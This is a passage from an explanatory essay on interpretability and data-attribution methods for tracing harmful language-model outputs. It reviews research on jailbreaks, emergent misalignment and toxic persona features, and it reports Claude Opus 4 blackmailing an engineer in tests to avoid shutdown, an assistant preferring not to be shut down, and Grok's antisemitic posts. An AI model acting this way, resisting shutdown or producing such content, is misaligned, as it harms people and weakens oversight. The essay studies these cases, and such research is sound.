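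Ablation, the simplest intervention, removes what one component contributes, either by setting its output to zero or by replacing it with its average over many other texts (mean ablation). It doesn't need the matched run. If ablating an attention head at "was" makes " convicted" less likely, the head contributed to that prediction. But it may have contributed only information useful in any sentence, such as grammatical information, and nothing specific to the verdict.

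Steering adds a direction d to an activation, often at many positions at once:

h′ = h + c · d

The number c sets the strength. If it is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. For example, adding a direction associated with witnesses might make the accusation less likely. This would show the effect of adding the direction, but the original run may have contained little of it.

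Activation patching uses both runs:

1. Process the original context and record the probability of " convicted", which is 0.30.
2. Process the edited context and save its activations.
3. Process the original context again, but replace one head's output at "was" with the output saved from the matched run. Let the later layers work from the result.
4. Record the new probability of " convicted", say 0.20.

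Editing the reports lowered the probability by 0.29, and replacing this one head's output lowered it by 0.10. Researchers call the 0.10 an indirect effect, meaning the part of the edit's effect on the output that passes through this head.

indirect effect = P(" convicted" in the original run) − P(" convicted" in the patched run)

Unlike ablation, patching preserves most of the grammatical information in the head's output, because the head's output in the matched run contains the same information. Patching tests only the effect of what differs between the two runs, so the choice of matched run determines what the experiment measures.

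The indirect effects of different components don't have to add up to 0.29. Suppose two heads carry the verdict to "was". The investigator can replace one head's output in the original run, or insert one head's original output into the matched run.

| How the heads combine | Replacing one head in the original run | Inserting one head into the matched run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.30 stays at 0.30 | 0.01 rises to 0.30 |
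| Both are necessary | 0.30 falls to 0.01 | 0.01 stays at 0.01 |

In the top row, each head is a backup for the other, so the usual test shows no effect from either. Deletion had the same problem with the two reports. Patching in both directions solves it for two heads, but a large model has thousands of components. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note that testing n components one at a time takes n runs, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Gradients can estimate all the individual effects at once, but they may miss components that matter.

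### Which components carry the effect

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, used patching to locate the source of harmful output in six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. The models have between 1 and 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each test paired a harmful request with a harmless one that differed in a few words. The researchers patched activations from the harmless run into the harmful one and measured the effect on the first token of the reply:

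indirect effect of M = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_patched − P_harmless|

M is the component, and the vertical bars mean the sum of absolute differences in probability over the whole vocabulary, a distance between 0 and 2. In Berg's case, the original and matched runs are 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58 apart. If patching changes the probability of " convicted" to 0.20 and that of " a" to 0.65, the distance falls to 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38, so the indirect effect is 0.58 − 0.38 = 0.20.

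Late feed-forward blocks had the largest positive effects, from about 0.01 in one Llama model to 0.25 in one Qwen model. Most attention blocks had effects close to zero. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful content comes from failures in the late feed-forward blocks, not from how attention moves information.

The experiment doesn't establish this. The two requests differ in topic, in harmfulness and often in whether the model refuses, and the distance combines all these differences. Zhao and colleagues found that models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a late block with a large effect might help produce refusals or only encode the topic. The attention result is also weaker than it looks, because patching one block at a time can't detect blocks that compensate for each other.

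The results for whole layers are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the test replaced the activations at every position in a layer. Later layers compute everything from those activations, so when the two requests have the same number of tokens, the patched model should give exactly the same output as it gives for the harmless request. The indirect effect should then be at its maximum for every layer. Ganguli and Moraffah report values near zero in the middle layers and below zero in the last one, so the experiment probably replaced something else.

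The evidence about individual neurons is weaker still. The researchers patched small groups of neighbouring entries and found effects of around one ten-thousandth. In most of the models, the late layers had no statistically significant peak. An effect spread thinly over thousands of neurons would produce the same result. That seems a more natural reading than Ganguli and Moraffah's, which is that the result confirms that a very small set of neurons acts as a gate for harmful content.

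In one pair of requests that the researchers describe in detail, patching a late layer changed the model's most likely first token from "calor" to "shelter". The paper presents this change as a way past the model's safeguards, but neither word looks like the start of a refusal or of an answer. The researchers also used their findings to build a defence that steers late layers towards harmlessness, but it improved the model's performance by only about 4%.

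A better way to locate important components is to train a score for each one, as Arora and colleagues do. The training aims to preserve the model's behaviour when the highest-scoring components keep their own values and the others take theirs from a matched run. This method reached 5.6 on a standard benchmark, against 1.95 for the runner-up. But it learns the scores from many examples of the same task, such as subtraction or choosing between two names, so the ranking describes how a model performs the task in general.

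### Explaining one output or many

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, wanted to explain individual cases. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Their method, LOCA, looks for a few changes to the model's activations that make it refuse after all. It patches from a run in which the model refused the plain request, but only along one sparse autoencoder feature at one token:

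h′ = h − (v · h) v + (v · h₀) v

Here h is the activation in the jailbreak run, h₀ is the matching activation in the refusal run, and v is the feature's direction, with length 1. Only the part of h along v changes. LOCA uses gradients to estimate which change would bring the output closest to the refusal, makes that change, and then repeats the calculation, up to 20 times.

In Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA needed an average of 6 to 8 changes in early layers. It needed about 9 in Gemma 3 27B, 10 in Qwen 3 8B and 12 in Gemma 2 2B. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted for comparison often failed even after 20 changes. The paper reports 225 suitable cases for Llama and a sample of 140 for Gemma 3, although a caption mentions 50.

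For these counts, Kumar and Ahuja classed a case as a refusal when the model's most likely first token matched the first token of its refusal of the plain request. This can misclassify answers, because many refusals start with "I" and so do many other sentences. In 10% of the Llama cases and 5.5% of the Gemma 2 cases, the jailbroken answer already began with the same word as the refusal. The researchers also had an automatic grader judge complete answers in 50 Llama cases, and LOCA again did better than the other two methods. But they ran that test after all 20 changes, so it doesn't show that six are enough to stop a harmful answer.

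The first-token measure would fail in Berg's case because the truthful token " a" was already the most likely one after "was". LOCA would therefore report that the chatbot needed no changes. An investigator would need a different target, such as reducing the probability of " convicted" to 0.01.

In one LOCA example, two changes in a middle layer of Llama were enough to bring back the first token of the refusal. One strengthened a feature active on harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature active on requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak had made the request look less harmful and more like harmless programming. In an early layer, the same case took five changes. The first involved a feature with no clear meaning, and the last strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, the opposite of what one would expect. The researchers think they probably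 misinterpreted that feature.

A jailbreak and a plain request usually differ in length, so LOCA repeats or skips tokens of the plain request until the lengths match. But pairing the tokens at random worked about as well. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most tokens in the plain request carry similar safety information. If so, a successful patch is weak evidence of which word in the plain request made the difference.

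OpenAI's researchers used features to explain a type of behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, started from mean ablation. They measure how much replacing a feature's value with its average would increase the loss L, the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. Their autoencoders typically have about two million features, far too many to ablate one by one, so they estimate the increase from the gradient:

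δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of L with respect to a. If g · d is −0.5 and the feature's value is 2 above its average, then δ is 1, so ablating the feature should increase L by 1 and reduce a probability of 0.30 to about 0.11. As with gradient times input, saturation can make this estimate inaccurate.

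Dupre la Tour and Mossing then subtract the score for a different answer to the same prompt. In Berg's case, this allows a comparison between the two kinds of run that were useless for patching. Their activations up to "was" are identical, but the gradients for " convicted" and " a" differ, so the subtraction estimates which features favoured the accusation over the truthful answer.

OpenAI tried the method on two misbehaving models. The first had broadly harmful tendencies after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and the researchers used 35 pairs of harmful and acceptable answers from it. The second sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they used 148 pairs from it. For each model, they averaged the scores over the tokens of each prompt and over all pairs, then selected the 100 features with the highest averages.

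The researchers checked the selection by steering. They suppressed each feature in the misbehaving model, strengthened it in a separate, well-behaved model, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. Compared with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models, more of the selected features changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. The same feature ranked first in both studies. Strengthening it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%. The researchers named it "provocative" because it is associated with words such as "outrage" and with heated political writing.

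This is good evidence that the feature can cause both kinds of misbehaviour, but weaker evidence that it caused any particular answer. Averaging removes noise from specific prompts and words, and Berg's lawyer may want to know about those specifics. A feature with an average score of 0.5 over 35 pairs could have scored 0.7 in 25 of them and 0 in the other ten. If the answer under investigation is one of the ten, the feature did not contribute to it. The steering check doesn't show whether the feature caused that answer either, because it generates new answers, some from a different model.

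### Tracing a path through the model

A list of important features doesn't explain how they work together. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents diagrams, called attribution graphs, of the connections inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Each node is a feature, and each arrow is an estimate of how much one feature influenced another for a particular prompt and output token.

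The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), presents the method. Researchers train a more interpretable replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks; the one for Haiku has 30 million features. For each prompt, they hold the attention weights fixed at their values from the real run. They add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the replacement and the real model, but no one can interpret these nodes. They then remove the weakest nodes and arrows, and group similar features by hand.

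For the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas and from there to Austin. The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained arrows directly from Dallas to Austin.

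Another of their cases is closer to Berg's because it involves a false statement about a real person. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. Karpathy's name weakly activated some of these "known answer" features, although the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

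This explains why Haiku answered instead of declining, but not why it chose that paper. Lindsey and colleagues attribute that choice to a plausible guess. In Berg's case, two reports containing her name might similarly activate "known answer" features, which would help explain why the chatbot answered confidently but not why it answered " convicted".

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper presents only successes. Even in those, they say, the graphs capture a small fraction of the mechanisms. In the experiments on familiar names, they had to change features by much more than the features' normal activity to get interesting effects, which suggests that other mechanisms were also involved. They found several mechanisms running in parallel for almost every prompt. They also warn against relying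 on the method for safety audits, because it would quite likely miss the computation that mattered.

The original method treats attention as fixed, which is a serious gap in the Berg example. If a head at "was" took information from "convicted" but not from "witness", the method can't explain why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs four months later. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for identifying the signals that make a head attend to a certain token, using a single run of the real model and no replacement model.

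Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, used attribution graphs to study jailbreaks of Llama-2-7B-chat. They compared 30 pairs of harmless and adversarial prompts and looked for features that became active only under attack. For each of the four attacks that succeeded, they set the three most active of these features to zero, but the model still did not refuse.

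Wagle and colleagues offer several reasons. The three features made up only about 15% of the new activity. The researchers had chosen them for how active they were, and a very active feature may have little influence on the output. Other features may also have compensated for the loss, although the paper doesn't show the analysis for this. The reported results contradict the abstract's claim that targeted interventions improved robustness.

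Four failures with badly chosen features can't establish the paper's conclusion that jailbreaks work through distributed pathways rather than individual features. The graphs covered only early layers, so the decisive features might have been in later ones. The experiment also only removed features, whereas one of LOCA's two changes in the middle layer strengthened a feature that the jailbreak had weakened. It also isn't certain that all four attacks succeeded. The researchers judged replies of ten tokens, and one that they counted as a success began "As a responsible and ethical AI language", although they say it went on to give technical content.

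Attacks did succeed more often when the paths through the graph changed more (a correlation of 0.46). But in another 500 pairs, where the harmless and adversarial prompts had unrelated topics, this measure was exactly zero every time because the two graphs had no paths in common to compare.

### More than one correct circuit

Even if a circuit, a small part of the network that seems to have produced the accusation, passes every test, other circuits might pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to check nearly every possibility.

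One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR through different intermediate steps. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could instead check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and accept either.

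Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were doing. The researchers also started with two candidate procedures and tested each one by changing an intermediate step, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. Both procedures passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

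Larger networks usually had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, which might be mildly encouraging for language models, since they learn many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks and that the problem may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who thinks it disappears at larger scale should demonstrate that.

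They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. An operator who wants to prevent false accusations can use any circuit that correctly predicts what an intervention will do. Berg's lawyer has a harder task, because arguing that the chatbot confused the witness with the defendant would require ruling out a circuit in which it only copied a word, even if the circuits for both explanations predict the same probability of 0.30.

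LOCA's worked example raises a similar question in a real language model. Two changes in a middle layer restored the first token of a refusal, and so did five changes in an early layer. The two sets of changes could be different stages of the same process, but the experiment doesn't show that they are.

### Preventing an output and producing it

Preventing an output shows that an intervention can control it, which is enough for a safeguard but doesn't explain what caused the output. Aspirin can relieve a headache, for example, but a lack of aspirin didn't cause it. Similarly, an investigator could strengthen the "can't answer" features in Berg's chatbot until it declined to answer. The accusation would disappear whether the model had copied a word, confused two people or relied on a general association, so the test wouldn't show which of these had happened.

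This objection applies less to patching, which uses values from a real run, but patching combines those values in ways that may never occur naturally. After a patch, one head at "was" carries information from reports without a conviction, while the other heads still carry information from reports with one. Perhaps no text would put the model in that state. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over whether some interventions activate "dormant pathways", routes through the network that play no part in its normal processing. Defenders of the disputed method replied that people can still use its explanations to predict and control the model. That may be a good answer for an engineer, but someone asking what produced a particular sentence needs to identify a route the model used when producing it.

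Sparse autoencoders and similar feature dictionaries lose further information. Wagle and colleagues measured how far the output of their reconstructed model diverged from that of the original, with 0 meaning the two were identical. The divergence was about 47 with the features alone and 0.0014 with error nodes, which consist of whatever the features got wrong. The features alone therefore reproduced the model very badly, and the close match with error nodes isn't evidence that the features were good. If the cause of an accusation lies in the error nodes, the graph can contain that cause without anyone being able to interpret it.

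Most of the evidence also comes from small open models. The models studied by Ganguli and Moraffah, Arora and colleagues, and Wagle and colleagues have at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest used for LOCA has 27 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI could study their own models because they have access to the networks, but an outside investigator who can only send questions to Berg's chatbot can't patch anything inside it.

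With access, the investigator could make the tests more convincing by predicting a specific new output, as the Dallas experiment did. Almost any disruption might have stopped Haiku from answering "Austin", but only changing the U.S. state it was using would be expected to produce "Sacramento".

In Berg's case, the investigator could prepare a third run in which both reports say "acquitted" instead of "convicted". If a head copies the verdict, patching its output from this run into the original should make " acquitted" more likely after "was". If the head only signals that the text is about a fraud trial, the patch should change little, because the third run is also about a fraud trial.

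A fourth run, in which the reports say that the court convicted Berg herself, could test whether the head distinguishes between people. If patching the head's output from this run into the original raises the probability of " convicted" well above 0.30, the head normally passes on some information about whom the court convicted. If the probability stays at 0.30, the part of the head's output that affects the answer does not depend on whether the convicted person was Berg or someone else.

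## Causes outside the single run: training data, fine-tuning and deployment

Patching can show that an attention head passed the verdict on to "was", but not why the model has such a head. The parameters, the context, the sampler's settings and its random numbers fully determine a run. Suppose two companies trained models on different data and, by coincidence, arrived at identical parameters. Every attribution score, attention map, probe reading and patching result would be the same for both models, so an investigator could not use them to determine which data a model was trained on.

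Analysing a single run also can't show why the prompt contains a particular instruction. An employee of Berg's operator may have asked for "one confident sentence" because customers disliked hedging, or may have pasted the line from another product by mistake, and the tokens would be the same either way. To learn why the model or the prompt is as it is, the investigator needs other evidence, such as the training data, a comparison between models, or the company's records.

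### Influence functions

Training-data attribution estimates which training documents made an output more or less likely. Its classic tool is the influence function, which Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied to models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how an output would change if one document had counted slightly more in training:

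change in L(output) ≈ −ε · ∇L(output) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(document)

As before, L is the loss (a text's negative log probability), and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. In theory, training ends where the total loss is lowest. Giving a document a little extra weight ε moves that lowest point by −ε · H⁻¹ · ∇L(document), and multiplying this shift by ∇L(output) gives the change in the output's loss. If that change were −0.05 for " convicted", its probability would rise from 0.30 to about 0.315.

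Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model, because H has 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues replaced H with a much simpler approximation, considered only the feed-forward blocks, and searched only a fraction of the pretraining text.

Influence functions also have a problem that more computing power wouldn't solve. Earlier research found that their estimates for neural networks often poorly match the effect of actually adding or removing a document. They describe small shifts around the finished model, so Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss larger events in training, such as the formation of a complex circuit. If the accusation against Berg depends on a circuit that copies verdicts, the estimate may miss how that circuit formed.

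The results can still be suggestive. In one test, a user asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage found was from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages, including one about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but little else.

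The assistant was a fine-tuned model, but Grosse and colleagues calculated influences in pretrained models. Their result is therefore evidence about where the assistant could have learned such a reply, but not about why fine-tuning did not remove it. They also found that influence was usually spread over many documents, so the reply should not be attributed to text about Hal alone.

### Stating a claim and making it more likely

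Someone looking for the origin of the accusation would probably begin by searching the training data for "Anna Berg" and "fraud". That search finds documents that state the claim, but different documents may have made the model more likely to state it.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million web passages, so they knew all of its training data. For about 5,400 facts, they ranked the passages with an ordinary keyword search and with TrackStar, their own gradient-based method. TrackStar compresses each passage's gradient, corrects it with an approximation of H, and scales it to length 1 so that long passages don't dominate the ranking.

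Keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact. Its top ten results included at least one such passage for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. The researchers then trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much more probable the fact became. The average increase was 2.11% for TrackStar's passages and 0.83% for keyword search's. Adding a training step on a passage differs from training the model without that passage from the start, but retraining the model for every passage would have taken far too much computation.

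Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers. In 28.5% of cases, at least one top passage stated the model's answer, and many of these answers were right in another sense. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, but the dataset expected "comedian". Many more of the top passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests the model was guessing from partial information. It seems to guess in a similar way when it is right. For example, it correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu.

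The training data may contain no document that accuses Berg. Thousands of accurate crime reports about other people could have influenced the output, and deleting any one of them would barely change it. A developer who searched the data for her name and found nothing would therefore be wrong to rule out the training data as a cause.

A training document can influence an output on a different subject. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model with harmful tendencies generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers discarded every sequence that contained a number with negative associations, such as 666 or 911. A search for hateful or dangerous text would not have found the remaining sequences, but training another model on them could still make that model misaligned, which here means that it expressed harmful aims or gave malicious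 advice.

### A test with planted documents

Most real training data have no labels showing which examples caused a given output, so Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted the problem examples themselves. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mostly harmless examples. For one test, they mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones. For another, they added a secret trigger, "TY", to 250 of 5,000 examples, which changed the sentiment of the answer. For a third, they added 100 factual errors to 900 clean examples, replacing silver with "Na" (the symbol for sodium) or Canada with Korea. After training on these errors, the models repeated them on 78% to 87% of test questions, but they never did so after clean training.

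Their method, RepT, avoids gradients with respect to billions of parameters. It describes each example by two lists of numbers joined together:

signature = (activation at the last prompt token, gradient at the first response token)

In RepT, the gradient describes how the activation would have to change to make the response more likely. RepT ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their signatures and that of the bad output. It takes both the activation and the gradient from a layer where activations change a lot from one layer to the next, or from the last layer if none stands out.

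| Planted examples among the top 100 | RepT | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 98 to 100 | 43 to 56 |
| Secret trigger | almost 100 | 5 to 10 |
| Factual errors | 88 to 98 | 34 to 53 |

The ranges cover the three models, and the numbers are averages over many test outputs. Random ranking would find about five of the harmful or triggered examples. On one model, RepT took 22 minutes, compared with 20 hours for the standard influence function.

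These results are impressive for a search tool, but Li and colleagues also describe the examples and words it finds as causes, which the test doesn't establish. The 250 harmful examples did cause the harmful behaviour as a group, because training on clean data didn't produce it. But RepT's score measures similarity, and the researchers didn't retrain the model without the top-ranked examples. With 250 similar examples, removing the top one might have no more effect than deleting one of Berg's two trial reports.

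The six competing methods did not include a plain text search, though searching the answers for "Na" might have found most of the planted errors about silver without using the model. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is also a much easier case than pretraining on an enormous body of text in which nobody has planted anything.

Other researchers share these doubts. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effect of changing the data. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call finding the most influential training data a "fundamental open problem". *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim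 they want to make about the data. For example, a developer might want one attribution result for a copyright dispute and a different one for a defamation suit over the same model.

### Bad code and a hitman

The surest way to learn how a set of training data affects a model is to train one model with it and another without it. This is practical for fine-tuning, and it has produced a strange finding about harmful outputs.

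In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. One fine-tuned model suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband hire a hitman, and others recommended that AI enslave humanity. The group first reported this effect in 2025 in *Emergent Misalignment*, and it now goes by that name.

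Neither fine-tuning on secure code nor training a model to comply with harmful requests produced the broad misalignment. The most informative comparison used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for example for teaching, and the misalignment didn't appear there either. The code alone therefore can't explain it, and Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intent that the assistant's answers seem to express.

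Other groups produced the effect using bad medical, legal and financial advice instead of code, with misalignment rates of up to 40%. It was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50% in GPT-4.1. It also occurred in a pretrained model with no chat training, so it doesn't depend on how a particular company turns a model into an assistant.

If an investigator had only the answer about the hitman, attribution would probably give high scores to "husband" and "had enough", and a probe might show that the activations encoded harm. Both results could be correct, but neither would identify the Python code used in fine-tuning as a cause. For that, the investigator would have to compare the model with one that had not been through the same fine-tuning.

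### The toxic persona

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compares GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad code or advice. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations, ran 44 prompts through both versions of the model, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning.

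The researchers kept the top 1,000 features and steered the original GPT-4o with each. Ten stood out for producing misaligned answers without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Steering the misaligned models away from these ten features made them less misaligned, which is stronger evidence because the researchers had selected the features partly for their effect on the original model.

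The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several of the other features related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthened them because imitating a character who gives bad advice makes the model more likely to produce the bad advice in the training data. On this account, the harm spreads beyond bad advice because the character also behaves badly in other ways.

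The change in the toxic persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the set examined. The activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the fine-tuning data were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on secure code for just 35 steps reduced its misalignment to 0.1%.

There is good evidence that the feature can control this behaviour, and a plausible explanation of how fine-tuning activates it. But it would be a mistake to look for the toxic persona behind every harmful output. Steering towards it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering towards a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. A normal reading for the toxic persona would therefore do little to explain why a chatbot made a false statement about Berg. The researchers also acknowledge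 that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew the behaviour, could reproduce it at will, and had changed the model only briefly.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach with four open models and then tried to trace the features back to pretraining. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. About a fifth of their 126 candidate features caused misalignment when used for steering, and random features almost never did. The features that had changed most did not have the strongest effects, which is a reason to rank features by estimated influence on an answer, as OpenAI's later attribution method does.

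The models' pretraining data are secret, so Vetter and colleagues searched a million documents from a public collection instead. The features were most active on fan pages about villains, stories of domination, and sarcastic opinion pieces. These matches suggest where the personas come from, but fine-tuning models on the documents, cleaned up and paired with suitable prompts, produced few misaligned answers. The rate never exceeded 4.6%, and the model that reached it was incoherent 32% of the time.

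New questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same documents worked better, producing up to 10.8% misaligned answers with less than 10% incoherence. In Gemma 3 27B, the highest rate was 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents with the same training settings. The villain content therefore explains some of the misalignment, but the format or the machine-written style also contributed. These results don't show that documents like these created the features during pretraining, as the researchers acknowledge. Testing that would require adding or removing such text during training.

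### Did stories about evil AI cause blackmail?

A much more widely reported claim has the same gap. In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in up to 96% of runs to avoid being shut down. In May 2026, the company said on X that it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). Ars Technica (2026) ran the headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*.

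Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues began with three hypotheses in Anthropic's technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, some other part of the later training might have generalised badly, or safety training might not have covered such situations, leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now consider the third largely responsible.

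Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the blackmail tests gave the model control of tools such as email. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes running a scaled-down version of this training on a smaller model. The rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, which fits the claim that safety training failed to remove the behaviour and counts against the idea that the training created it.

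Other evidence concerns how Claude expects AI characters to behave. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a random name instead of "Claude". Training models on invented stories about AIs that behave well reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set that combined such stories with documents about Claude's principles reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

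These experiments are good evidence that the tendency was already there after pretraining and that text about AI can weaken it, but they don't show which text produced it. Kutasov and colleagues write only that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. They didn't trace the blackmail to particular documents or train a model without those stories. Pretraining text also includes many accounts of people blackmailing each other when cornered, which could be another source.

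The success of training on good stories is not strong evidence that bad stories caused the blackmail, because very different training also worked. Conversations in which Claude advises a user about the user's own ethical dilemma reduced misbehaviour about as much as a dataset 28 times larger that closely imitated the tests, but that result would not lead anyone to conclude that bad advice in the training data had caused the blackmail.

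A direct test requires pretraining models from scratch. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The researchers wrote extra training documents to match one set of questions but not the other.

| Pretraining data | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
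|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training data about AI evidently can affect a model's choices. This evidence comes from outside Anthropic and supports the company's general idea, but it gives less support to the claim about evil AI. The filter removed neutral and positive text about AI along with the negative, so the drop from 45% to 31% can't be attributed to removing the negative text alone. Adding text about misbehaving AI had a modest effect on matching questions and none on the others. After fine-tuning, the model trained on that added text made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary web text.

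Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, nobody can predict how a finished assistant will behave from the amount of science fiction in its training data. Their models were also small and answered questions with two options, a much simpler task than finding an affair in an engineer's email and using it for blackmail. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and the Hal passage that Grosse and colleagues found gives it some support, but the company has yet to show that removing such stories would have prevented the blackmail.

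### Sixteen hours of Grok

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Several explanations soon appeared.

xAI blamed an update to the software that prepares Grok's context. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, stayed active for 16 hours, and inserted a set of outdated instructions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that an instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, including extremist ones. xAI stated that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

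Musk gave a different impression on 12 July. He wrote in a post, reproduced by Maginative, that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the pretrained model on which a company builds its products.

xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions on purpose. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend the company added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Her fact-check concluded that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it collects had all probably played a role, which makes it unlikely that the cause had nothing to do with the model.

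xAI and Musk may not contradict each other, though. If xAI meant only that nobody had changed the model's parameters that night, its statement could be true even if the model was unusually ready to follow such instructions into antisemitism. The update would then explain why the posts began on that night, and training would explain why the update had such an effect. The statement is misleading if readers take it to mean that any model would have done the same.

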